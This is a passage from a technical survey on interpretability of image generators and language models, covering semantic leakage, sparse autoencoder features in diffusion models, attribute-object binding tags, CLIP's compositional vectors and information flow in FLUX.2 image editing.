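The last column shows what can happen in six attempts, not how often a single picture leaks. The lettering was also unusually suggestive because much of it described a scene or gave an instruction, so an ordinary shop sign may have less effect. Still, the models that spelled best leaked the most. In their strong cases, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 wrote the tested words correctly 92% of the time on average.

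In the decoded estimates from FLUX.2 dev, scene content related to the lettering appears before the letters are legible, which suggests that the leak happens while the scene is taking shape. This fits the general order of denoising, in which coarse structure forms before fine detail such as letters. The model needs the quoted words late in the process, but their vectors are available from the first step.

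To reduce this leakage, the researchers masked the parts of the quoted words' vectors that mattered most for the first 20 steps, then restored them for the lettering. On 120 prompts designed to provoke leakage, the leakage rate fell from 97.5% to 65.0%, and the share of words written correctly stayed at about 77%. On two sets of ordinary lettering prompts, that share fell from 98.5% to 95.0% on one and from 93.7% to 86.7% on the other.

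The drop shows that the quoted words' vectors cause some of the leakage during the early steps. Much of the rest may come from later tokens. FLUX.2 dev's encoder is causal, so the vector of every token after the quotation, including the markers at the end of the chat template, can contain the quotation's meaning. One test would be to replace those later vectors, again only in the early steps, with ones from a prompt that has neutral lettering.

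## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples, unlike Baek and colleagues' probes for omission. This makes them suitable for studying a wrong colour or a fused animal, where the cause may be something nobody thought to label.

Reading neurons directly is less helpful, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

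### From an activation to a list of features

The input is an activation $h$, the internal vector at one patch or token. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write the encoder and decoder as

$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\big), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $s$ has one number per feature, which gives how active that feature is. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the training objective for this version:

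$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of $h$, and the second penalises using many features to get it.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "cube" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "wooden". The encoder uses the same directions, and all offsets are zero. For $h$ = (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −1, so ReLU gives $s$ = (2, 1, 0). The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), which matches $h$ exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

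A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features. In the example, setting $k = 1$ keeps only "red", so the reconstruction becomes (2, 0) and "cube" is missing from the list even though the activation contains it.

Training produces numbered directions, or features, which researchers name afterwards. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi automated the naming in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), using pictures generated from 40,000 prompts. Other models outlined and named the objects in each picture. The researchers then gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5.

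### Choosing the layer, the step and the size

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, which can produce a picture in a single denoising step. Of the 11 transformer blocks that use the prompt, they chose the four with the largest effect on the picture and trained autoencoders on each block's update, which is its output minus its input. They ran 1.5 million captions through the model. Each caption gave a 16 by 16 grid of vectors per block, for a total of 384 million vectors per block.

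Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more features or let more be active at once, so reconstruction quality doesn't provide a stopping point. A list of 160 features is also harder to interpret than a list of ten. The effect of sparsity depends on the model. When Olson and colleagues trained classifiers on the features of two vision models, accuracy barely changed with sparsity for DINOv2 but fell at high sparsity for CLIP.

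Which denoising step to examine depends on the failure. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Surkov and colleagues trained theirs only on one-step generation, but the autoencoders also reconstructed activations well in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in ordinary multi-step SDXL. If an investigator suspects the text encoder, they can train an autoencoder on its vectors instead.

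### What the features do in SDXL Turbo

To test whether the model uses a feature, Surkov and colleagues add its direction $f$ to a block's update $\Delta D$ at chosen positions:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength at row $i$ and column $j$. A positive value switches the feature on, and subtracting the amount currently present switches it off. In the numerical example, subtracting 2 × (1, 0) from (2, 1) removes "red" and leaves "cube". In models with classifier-free guidance, the researchers added the feature in the prompted pass and subtracted it in the unprompted pass, because adding it to both largely cancelled the effect.

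From such experiments, they proposed a division of labour between the four blocks:

| Block | Apparent role |
|---|---|
| down.2.1 | overall composition |
| mid.0 | unclear, possibly abstract information |
| up.0.0 | objects and local details |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style |

The researchers then measured the effects on 296 pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny, starting both runs in a pair from the same noise. They moved the features that differed most between the two animals from one animal's area to the other's and checked how far the picture changed in the intended way. For the same overall disturbance, moving features produced more of the intended change than moving single neurons or the whole activation. The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture, so removing its features from one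 place evidently doesn't stop the model from drawing it.

Ranking the features that differed between paired runs partly confirmed the blocks' roles. Most of the features for adding, deleting or changing objects came from up.0.0, and most of the features for colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1. Few came from down.2.1, although switching its features by hand had strong effects. The two runs in a pair shared their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions probably matched. Such a comparison can therefore miss the block that determines the layout.

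The researchers kept only pairs in which both pictures showed what the prompt asked for, so these results apply only to successful generations. They also switched features on in FLUX.1 schnell, but they show only example pictures for that model.

### Features over the denoising steps

Tinaz and colleagues tested whether early features predict the layout of the finished picture. At each position, they took the most active features and represented their names as word vectors. They then marked the positions that best matched a noun from the prompt and compared the marked area with the object's outline in the finished picture. At the first step, when the decoded estimate showed nothing recognisable, the average overlap (IoU) was already about 0.26. By the middle step, accuracy had nearly levelled off.

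An IoU of 0.26 indicates a weak prediction. Marking the whole picture as the object scored about 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' test of attention maps, though that test used different pictures. The test of early features also left out nouns that the detector couldn't find in the finished picture, so it doesn't show whether those features can predict an omission.

Interventions give better evidence that the features matter early. The researchers tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. This worked in the early steps but not in the middle or late ones. In one middle-step attempt, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book while the original book stayed where it was. Features for a cartoon or painted look changed the style and preserved the layout in the middle steps, but early on they changed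 the composition without adding the style.

Separate autoencoders for each step have a drawback, which is that feature 12 at one step has no connection to feature 12 at the next. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, train one autoencoder, ReSAE, on the whole sequence of activations at each position. Much of an activation simply carries over from the step before, so they first subtract whatever a linear prediction can explain:

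$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at the $i$th recorded step, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ come from a regression. The autoencoder receives the first activation followed by the remainders $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on. A feature that appears at one step and then persists shows up mainly in one remainder, which shows when the feature first appeared.

To test how well ReSAE dates changes during generation, Yeung and colleagues used 290 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching from one prompt to the other at one of four known points. They estimated the switching point from the five features that changed most. The estimate was correct 60% of the time with ReSAE and 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, with an autoencoder trained on the same sequences without the subtraction.

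Separate autoencoders for each step can be better at identifying when a change happened. A classifier that used all their features found the switch 63% of the time, compared with 45% for ReSAE's features. However, separate autoencoders can't follow one feature from step to step. ReSAE shows only when and where something changed. Its five most changed features weren't enough to identify the kind of edit, and the researchers haven't established what individual features cause.

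### Comparing failed and successful seeds

Suppose "a red cube and a blue sphere" gives a red sphere in 30 of 100 seeds. Surkov and colleagues' ranking, which they designed for two prompts with the same noise, could also compare the two groups of seeds. For each feature $\rho$, let $s_\rho$ be its average activity in the sphere's area. The score is the difference between its shares of all feature activity:

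$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{failed}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{failed}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{successful}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{successful}}}$$

If "red" makes up 12% of the activity in failed seeds and 3% in successful ones, its score is 0.09. When an object such as a sphere is missing, it has no area to measure, so the averages have to cover the whole picture.

Four blocks with 5,120 features each give 20,480 comparisons, and about 1,000 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. It is therefore safer to rank the features on half of the seeds and check the highest-scoring ones on the other half. The investigator can then switch off the suspect feature in the failed seeds and, as a control, should switch off another feature that is about as active in the same area in a second set of runs.

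If the sphere turns blue, information about blue had reached its patches and "red" was overriding it. If it turns grey, the information about blue probably never arrived. If it stays red, another feature or block also supplies the colour. Even if the correction works, the error may have begun in an earlier block, with the "red" feature in up.0.1 only passing it on. Repeating the test in earlier blocks and steps would show how early the error appears.

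Some concepts are rare in a model's pictures whatever the prompt. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often concepts appear in natural and generated pictures. It scores each concept and labels those below 0.1 as suppressed and those above 0.9 as exaggerated. If a missing object belongs to a suppressed concept, the model may have trouble with the object itself rather than the combination.

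### What a list of features leaves out

The same four features, "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", describe both a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, explain this ambiguity as a limit of adding vectors. If a network represents a duck and a capybara by adding their vectors, the sum is the same whichever animal sits on top.

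A network that draws the right animal on top must represent the relation somehow. One possibility is to transform each vector before adding it:

$$r = Ax + By$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ act as slots, one for the animal on top and one for the animal below, so swapping $x$ and $y$ changes the result. An autoencoder trained on such sums would find two different directions for "duck", one per slot, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. The feature list would not show that both directions represent the same concept, and an investigator who switched off only one might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

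A network could also use a separate direction for every pair of concepts. With 1,000 concepts, that makes a million ordered pairs. An autoencoder can only learn the pairs that are common enough in its training data, and the rest become what Wattenberg and Viégas call "dark matter". Unusual combinations, which cause many of the failures in generated pictures, are the most likely to be missing from the learned features. Alternatively, a network could link an attribute to its object with matching tags that have no meaning of their own. Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture based on idealised cases, and they call for experiments.

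### Recovering the pairs from location

In an image model, each patch has its own list of active features. If "red" and "cube" are active on the left and "blue" and "sphere" on the right, it is easy to see which color goes with which shape.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much location helps in DINOv2. Each test picture contained 18 objects in various combinations of six colours and six shapes. Let $O$ be the set of coloured shapes that are present and $Z$ the model's internal vectors. The share of the information about $O$ that $Z$ contains is

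$$\beta = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. The first was 39.9 bits. Probes on the patches reduced it to 3.1 bits, so $\beta$ was 92%. The best probe on the summary token, a single vector for the whole picture, left 20.6 bits, for a $\beta$ of about 48%.

A linear probe on the summary token recovered only 14%, and less than 1% after Huang and colleagues subtracted what could be inferred from knowing which colours and shapes are present. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has nearly the same form as a linear probe, so a feature for "red cube" would probably do little better on that token, even though more complex probes can recover much of the information from it.

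These results support using location, but they come from a model that takes finished pictures as input, and they show only what a probe can extract. In a generator, the objects may not yet have separate locations at the steps when the error occurs. The grid can also be too coarse. In the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it is 8 by 8, so each position covers 64 by 64 pixels and can include parts of two objects.

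### Features for whole combinations

Some autoencoders learn a single feature for a combination of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" feature in place of separate "red" and "triangle" features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the sparsity penalty encourages this when two concepts often occur together. In the earlier numerical example, a single "red cube" feature with the direction (0.89, 0.45) can reproduce (2, 1) with an activity of 2.24. This lowers the loss from 0.3 to about 0.22, so training favours the combined feature if red cubes are common enough.

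A feature for a combination such as "red cube" records the pairing, but it makes lists of features harder to compare. If it replaces the separate "red" and "cube" features in some seeds, a search for the "red" feature will miss the colour in those seeds.

Even ordinary descriptions can greatly change which features are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features at a noun in language models before and after adding adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features, and more adjectives switched off more. Combined features don't seem to explain most of this, since autoencoders designed to avoid replacing general features with specific ones had similar losses. TopK makes some loss unavoidable, because a new feature can only enter a full list of active features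 by displacing another. A missing "sphere" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents the sphere.

### Choosing the features in advance

A supervised dictionary starts from a list of concepts the researcher chooses. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) built one for the text vectors of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a fixed set of concepts, such as "blond hair" and "on horseback", and gave each concept its own block of ten numbers. A block is all zeros unless the prompt contains its concept. They trained the numbers and a decoder together to reproduce the text vectors as closely as possible.

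To change a character's hair from brown to blond, the researchers emptied one block, filled the other and decoded the result. The hair colour was right in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, including those with combinations of hair, eyes and setting that were absent from the training prompts. Other details sometimes changed too.

The example prompts each describe one person, so the edits don't test whether the dictionary can keep two objects' colours apart. The concept "blond hair" already includes its object. To swap the colours of a cube and a sphere in the same way, the researcher would need separate concepts for "red cube", "blue cube", "red sphere" and "blue sphere". That is practical for one investigation, but the number of concepts grows quickly as objects and colours are added.

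*AlignSAE* (2025) uses supervision to give each relation its own slot in an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2, training the correct slot to activate most strongly. A similar slot for "on top of" would show that a prompt contains the relation, but not which object is on top.

### Do shared neurons cause binding errors?

Superposition itself could cause binding errors. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, argue that neurons shared by several features make it harder for CLIP's vision encoder to match attributes with objects. They showed the encoder 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes and recorded 24,576 neurons. One selective neuron responded to both circles and squares. Pairs of features with higher sharing scores tended to have image vectors that were closer together and easier to confuse.

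This is weak evidence. The researchers describe the correlation as weak, and they didn't alter any neurons to see whether binding changed. Their sharing score adds up how strongly the selective neurons respond to either feature, so two neurons that each respond to only one feature can score the same as two that respond to both. Their measure of confusion tests whether single features are easy to tell apart, rather than whether the encoder pairs them correctly.

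Two concepts can use the same neurons and still have clearly different directions, so sharing neurons doesn't have to mix them up. The claim also concerns CLIP's vision encoder, while the image generators that rely on CLIP use its text encoder. If the claim is right, it would matter more for automatic graders that rely on CLIP, such as GenEval's.

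## Testing how a model records which attribute belongs to which object

Wattenberg and Viégas suggested that a network could link an attribute to its object by giving both the same meaningless tag. Language models do something very similar, and they are the easiest models to test for it. A researcher can write that Ann has the key and Ben has the map, swap some internal vectors, and ask who has the map. Image generators are harder to test because they output only a picture, which someone then has to grade.

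### Swapping the tags of two people

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA-30b contexts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a matching sentence about Bob and Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. When they replaced the vectors at "France" with vectors for another country from a different context, the model's answer about Alice switched to the new country's capital, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. So the vectors at "France" contain both the country and something that ties it to Alice. Exchanging the two countries' positions barely changed the answers, so this tie isn't simply the word's location in the text.

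They proposed that each vector is a sum of content and a tag, which they call a binding vector. For the attribute $a$ and the entity $e$ in pair number $k$,

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k), \qquad \Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)$$

Subtracting the average vector at the first country from the average vector at the second, both taken over many contexts, estimates the difference between their tags. The countries themselves cancel out, leaving $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, since the pairs are numbered from 0. Adding this difference to the first country's vectors and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags. In the example with Ann and Ben, the model should then answer that Ann has the map.

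The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the original answers after such swaps:

| Tags swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

An accuracy near zero means the answers swapped, because a model that had lost the pairing would be right about half the time. The last row rules out general damage, since two swaps cancel each other. Adding random vectors of the same length had no effect.

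The tags also work across tasks. In a task with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original task's own tags and 33% for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task for which the model uses a different mechanism.

Binding can fail even if the model encodes every object and attribute perfectly. In the smaller LLaMA-13b, giving the two pairs tags that were close together lowered accuracy to about 50%. Probes for "key" and "map" would still succeed in such a case, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

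### Why long lists go wrong

With more pairs, tags based on order become less reliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups. They wanted to know what the model uses to find an answer, so they wrote pairs of prompts for which different methods give different answers:

| Run | List | Question |
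|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the patch | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

They copied the vector at the last token of the second run into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the vector means "the second pair", the model will answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model will answer "ale". The researchers call these the positional and lexical mechanisms. An answer of "pie" suggests a third, reflexive mechanism, in which the vector is a pointer to the word "pie" itself.

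The model would also have answered "pie" if the vector already contained the finished answer. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which wasn't in the original list. Patching at the same layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier vector was therefore a pointer to something that wasn't in the original list.

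In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. When none of the mechanisms predicted the answer, the model usually chose one from a group near the one the positional mechanism pointed to. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same U-shaped pattern in Gemma-2-2B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) used 3,000 prompts with nine pairs each to separate order-based from lexical binding in attention queries and keys.

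Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list, and the other two each add to the score of a single group. In Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions that assumed the model always picks group $i_P$ had a similarity of 0.44, which is worse than treating all the groups as equally likely.

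Suppose $w_{\text{pos}} = 10$ and only the positional term is active. With $\sigma = 1$, the correct group scores 3.99 and its neighbour 2.42, so the correct group is 4.8 times as likely after a softmax. With $\sigma = 3$, the scores are 1.33 and 1.26, and the groups are almost equally likely. Adding a lexical term of 3 for the correct group would then make it about 22 times as likely as its neighbour. The model therefore depends on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms for long lists, and when those are weak it tends to pick an attribute from a nearby group.

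If image generators bind in a similar way, then given a prompt describing five musicians, they should swap instruments more often between musicians mentioned next to each other than between those mentioned far apart. An investigator could count the swaps in finished pictures. Musicians mentioned next to each other may also appear side by side in the picture, where features spreading between adjacent patches could also cause swaps, so the prompt should give each musician a position that doesn't depend on the order of mention.

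### Leakage that isn't a binding error

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found semantic leakage in language models too. GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, and it wrote that he was a school bus driver. When they asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. The researchers compared this leakage to DALL-E 2's zebra crossings.

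One study measured leakage with 109 prompts, each paired with a control that leaves out the suspect word. A prompt scores 1 if its output is closer in meaning to that word than the control's output is, 0 if it is further away, and 0.5 for a tie. With no leakage, the average score should be 50%. Across 13 models and three automatic measures of similarity, the average ranged from 61% to 86%. Human judgments gave 67% for Llama 3 70B Instruct, slightly below the automatic scores of 71% to 77%.

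One explanation is that the model builds a profile of the man and treats his liking for yellow as a clue to his job. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this by attributing the preference to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. But the score measures how often an output moves towards the word for the preference, not how far, so it could miss a weaker effect.

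A second experiment used gender stereotypes to measure the size of the effect. After a sentence in which someone walked past a cosmetics store, or encountered something else associated with women, the models described the person as female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for neutral controls. Across all the stereotyped concepts, merely encountering one had 73% of the effect of engaging with it, for example by shopping at the store. Most of the effect therefore comes from the word's presence, although attribution adds to it.

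This matters for diagnosis because a red sphere next to a red cube may not be a binding error. The model may have linked "red" to the cube correctly and still made everything redder. The closest evidence from image generators is the leakage from lettering that Li, Wang and colleagues measured.

Telling a language model to ignore a word doesn't reliably stop the word from affecting what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word. Claude Opus 4.6 picked correctly 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the writer was told to avoid every theme associated with the word, accuracy fell to 25%. The word still affected the stories, because they avoided it so thoroughly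 that the guesser usually picked the wrong one.

Short jokes didn't leak at all, partly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was. Stories and pictures leave many more choices open. A more detailed prompt for a picture might therefore leak less, but these experiments can't show that. Some leakage may be useful. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) points out that it can help a text stay coherent, and it could do the same for a scene.

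### Locations as tags in vision-language models

Models that take pictures as input can use an object's location to track which features belong to it. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied Qwen2-VL-7B, which takes pictures and text and produces text. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the missing one. Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 computed the missing object's location. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then used that location to retrieve its colour and shape.

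The researchers tested this with a swap much like Feng and Steinhardt's. They estimated the average difference between the keys at two locations, then added it to one object's patches and subtracted it from the other's. When asked for the colour of one shape, the model now gave the colour of the other. The swap worked 93% to 99% of the time in layers 21 to 28, but far less often in earlier layers.

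Location tags were weaker when objects shared colours or shapes, and the model made more mistakes on such grids. To see whether the weak tags were responsible, Assouel and colleagues replaced the vector that encodes the missing object's location with an average from grids of more distinct objects:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, location replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
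| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Since it gives the model the correct location, the remaining errors probably arise elsewhere, perhaps when the model retrieves the features. The study covers one model, and the researchers don't know why shared features weaken the tags.

Training on pictures can also change how a model binds words in text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on lists of up to eight coloured shapes. One list gives each shape's colour, a second gives its item label, and the model has to find the item that goes with a given colour. On longer lists its accuracy was 37.2%. The researchers continued training with pictures in place of the colour descriptions, then mixed text back in. The model's accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%,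 though it had still never trained on more than eight objects.

Patching showed that the original model relied almost entirely on position, while the one trained on pictures mostly matched content, as in the lexical mechanism. Buzeta and colleagues explain that a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so its place in a sequence doesn't help the model. Pictures also take up many more tokens than short lists, and that extra length alone could help the model handle longer inputs. To test this, the researchers spread out the text lists with meaningless tokens, and accuracy reached 57.5% without any pictures. Exposure to longer inputs could therefore account for much of the gain, but the model trained on the spread-out lists still relied mainly on position.

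For both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the released version trained on pictures had a higher ratio of content-based to positional binding than the version that wasn't. The ratio was 1.28 compared with 1.22 for Qwen2.5, and 2.46 compared with 1.82 for Qwen3. The versions may also differ in other parts of their training, so pictures aren't necessarily the cause.

### What a single vector can bind

CLIP compresses a whole caption or picture into one vector, so it can't rely on separate tokens or locations. If that vector were just the sum of the words' vectors, the pairing would disappear. Let "red" be (1, 3), "blue" (2, 1), "cube" (1, 2) and "sphere" (4, 0). Then "red cube, blue sphere" gives

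$$(1,3) + (1,2) + (2,1) + (4,0) = (8,6)$$

and "blue cube, red sphere" adds the same four vectors in a different order, so it also gives (8, 6). No later network could tell the two captions apart.

Multiplying each colour vector by its shape vector, coordinate by coordinate, and then adding the products preserves the pairing. The red cube becomes (1, 6) and the blue sphere becomes (8, 0), which add up to (9, 6). The blue cube becomes (2, 2) and the red sphere becomes (4, 0), which add up to (6, 2).

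CLIP's vectors are close to a plain sum of the vectors for separate concepts, such as "red" and "cube". Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that this sum explains up to 84% of the variation in CLIP's vectors for captions and 71% for pictures. A sum with one vector per object, such as "red cube", explains up to 92% and 84%. What remains after subtracting the separate concepts contains information about which colour goes with which shape. Probes trained on this remainder could not identify colours and shapes individually, but they still identified whole objects with 99% accuracy from captions and 85% from pictures.

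Yet CLIP is poor at matching a caption to a picture when the two differ only in which attribute belongs to which object. Uselis and colleagues think its two encoders represent combinations in different and complicated ways. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene. For combinations the networks hadn't seen, the predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but for pictures they contained the right objects less than 20% of the time. The networks had not learned a general rule for combining "red" and "cube" into "red cube".

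A single vector can record which attribute belongs to which object. The researchers trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes with up to 125,000 possible objects. After seeing 40% of the objects, a model could recognise the others almost perfectly. The models whose vectors fitted a formula with multiplication generalised best.

CLIPScore compares a caption's vector with a picture's, so the mismatch between CLIP's encoders helps explain why it misses swapped attributes. Image generators don't make that comparison. They learn during training how to use the text encoder's output, so they could learn to extract which attribute belongs to which object from a caption's vector, but these experiments don't show whether they do.

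### Whether image generators use binding tags

None of these studies swapped binding tags in an image generator, so it is only a hypothesis that image generators use them. The hypothesis is plausible for models such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, whose text encoders are language models. But a language model uses its tags to answer a question, and an image prompt doesn't contain a question. The encoder may put matching tags on "red" and "cube", but the image model would have to learn to compare them.

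Spingarn and colleagues' context-free vectors are averaged over unrelated sentences, which should also blur a tag for "second object", so they give some indirect evidence about whether a model needs such tags. Attribute binding didn't get worse in FLUX.1 schnell, so that model doesn't seem to need them. It did get worse in FLUX.2 klein, which may be because that model uses them, but there are other possible explanations.

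A direct test would adapt Feng and Steinhardt's method:

1. Encode many prompts of the form "a red cube and a blue sphere", with different colours and objects.
2. Subtract the average vector at the first colour from the average at the second.
3. In a new prompt, add this difference to the first colour's vector and subtract it from the second's.
4. Generate pictures with the same seeds as before, and again with random vectors of the same length as a control.

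If the colours swap, and swapping the nouns' tags as well restores them, the image model uses the tags. But the difference will also contain information about word position, which may be enough to swap the colours. Varying the number of filler words in the first step would average out much of that information while keeping the objects in the same order.

### What text and image tokens carry in an image editor

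In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of binding in FLUX.2, an image generator that can edit or reuse a reference picture according to a text instruction. FLUX.2 processes tokens from the reference picture, the text and the new picture together in joint attention. The researchers traced how a colour, a style or a person's identity gets from the reference into the new picture. They ran 2,875 editing tasks, including object addition and removal, with instructions that never named the specific property, such as "draw a chair in this color".

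They used three interventions:

- They took the text tokens' vectors from partway through an edit and used them to generate a picture with no reference and an empty prompt. Anything that resembles the reference must have come through those vectors.
- They blocked attention to the reference, either from the text tokens or from the new picture's tokens.
- They copied the text tokens' vectors from one edit into another that had the same instruction but a different reference and seed.

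A vision-language model graded the results:

| Test | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears when generating from text tokens alone | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Lost when text can't attend to the reference | 86% | 97% | 46% |
| Lost when the new picture can't attend to the reference | 13% | 16% | 77% |
| Transfers with all text tokens | 92% | 88% | 1% |
| Transfers with padding tokens only | 85% | 82% | 0% |
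| Transfers with the instruction's words only | 0.4% | 3% | 0.4% |

Colour and style mostly pass from the reference picture into the text tokens, and from there into the new picture. Almost all of this information is in the padding tokens rather than the instruction's words. *Padding Tone* had found that FLUX.1 writes information about the prompt into its padding during denoising. Here, the padding also holds information from the reference picture.

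Information about identity mainly passes directly between image tokens. Ge and colleagues conclude that none of it passes through the text tokens, but blocking the text route destroyed identity in 46% of cases (second row), which suggests the text tokens do play a part. They may help the model use the reference correctly even if they don't contain the face itself. Colour and style also survived some of the blocks, so there are probably backup routes.

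These results suggest where to start when investigating a faulty edit. If the new picture has the wrong colour or style, the padding is the first place to patch. If it shows the wrong person, attention between the image tokens is a more likely cause. The results may not apply to other editors. Qwen-Image's editing version, for example, gives the reference picture to its text encoder, so its text tokens contain information about the picture from the start.

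The experiments also don't show how FLUX.2 assigns a reference colour to one of several objects. The word "chair" doesn't hold the colour, so something else has to connect the colour to the chair. An investigator could ask for a chair in the reference colour beside a table with no stated colour, then copy in the padding from an edit with a green reference. If only the chair turns green, the model can direct the colour to the right object. If the table turns green too, the padding may act on the whole picture, which would explain why a reference colour spreads.

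## Checking whether training taught the model the combination

If a model draws a yellow banana when the prompt asks for a blue one, the cause may lie in its training. One failed picture is compatible with three situations:

- The model never learned one of the concepts. FLUX.1 couldn't draw a tuba, for instance, even though its text encoder had represented one.
- It learned every concept but not how to combine them.
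- It can draw the combination, but the prompt doesn't bring it out.

Two tests help to separate these. The first prompts the model for each concept alone, and the second changes the model's internal vectors to push it towards the combination.

| Situation | Each concept alone | Combination from the prompt | Combination after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept not learned | at least one fails | fails | fails |
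| Combination not learned | works | fails | fails |
| Combination out of the prompt's reach | works | fails | works |

A success in the last column is stronger evidence than a failure. An intervention that produces a blue banana shows that the model can draw one, as with the rare scenes that ToRA elicited, but when an intervention fails, a better one might still have worked.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

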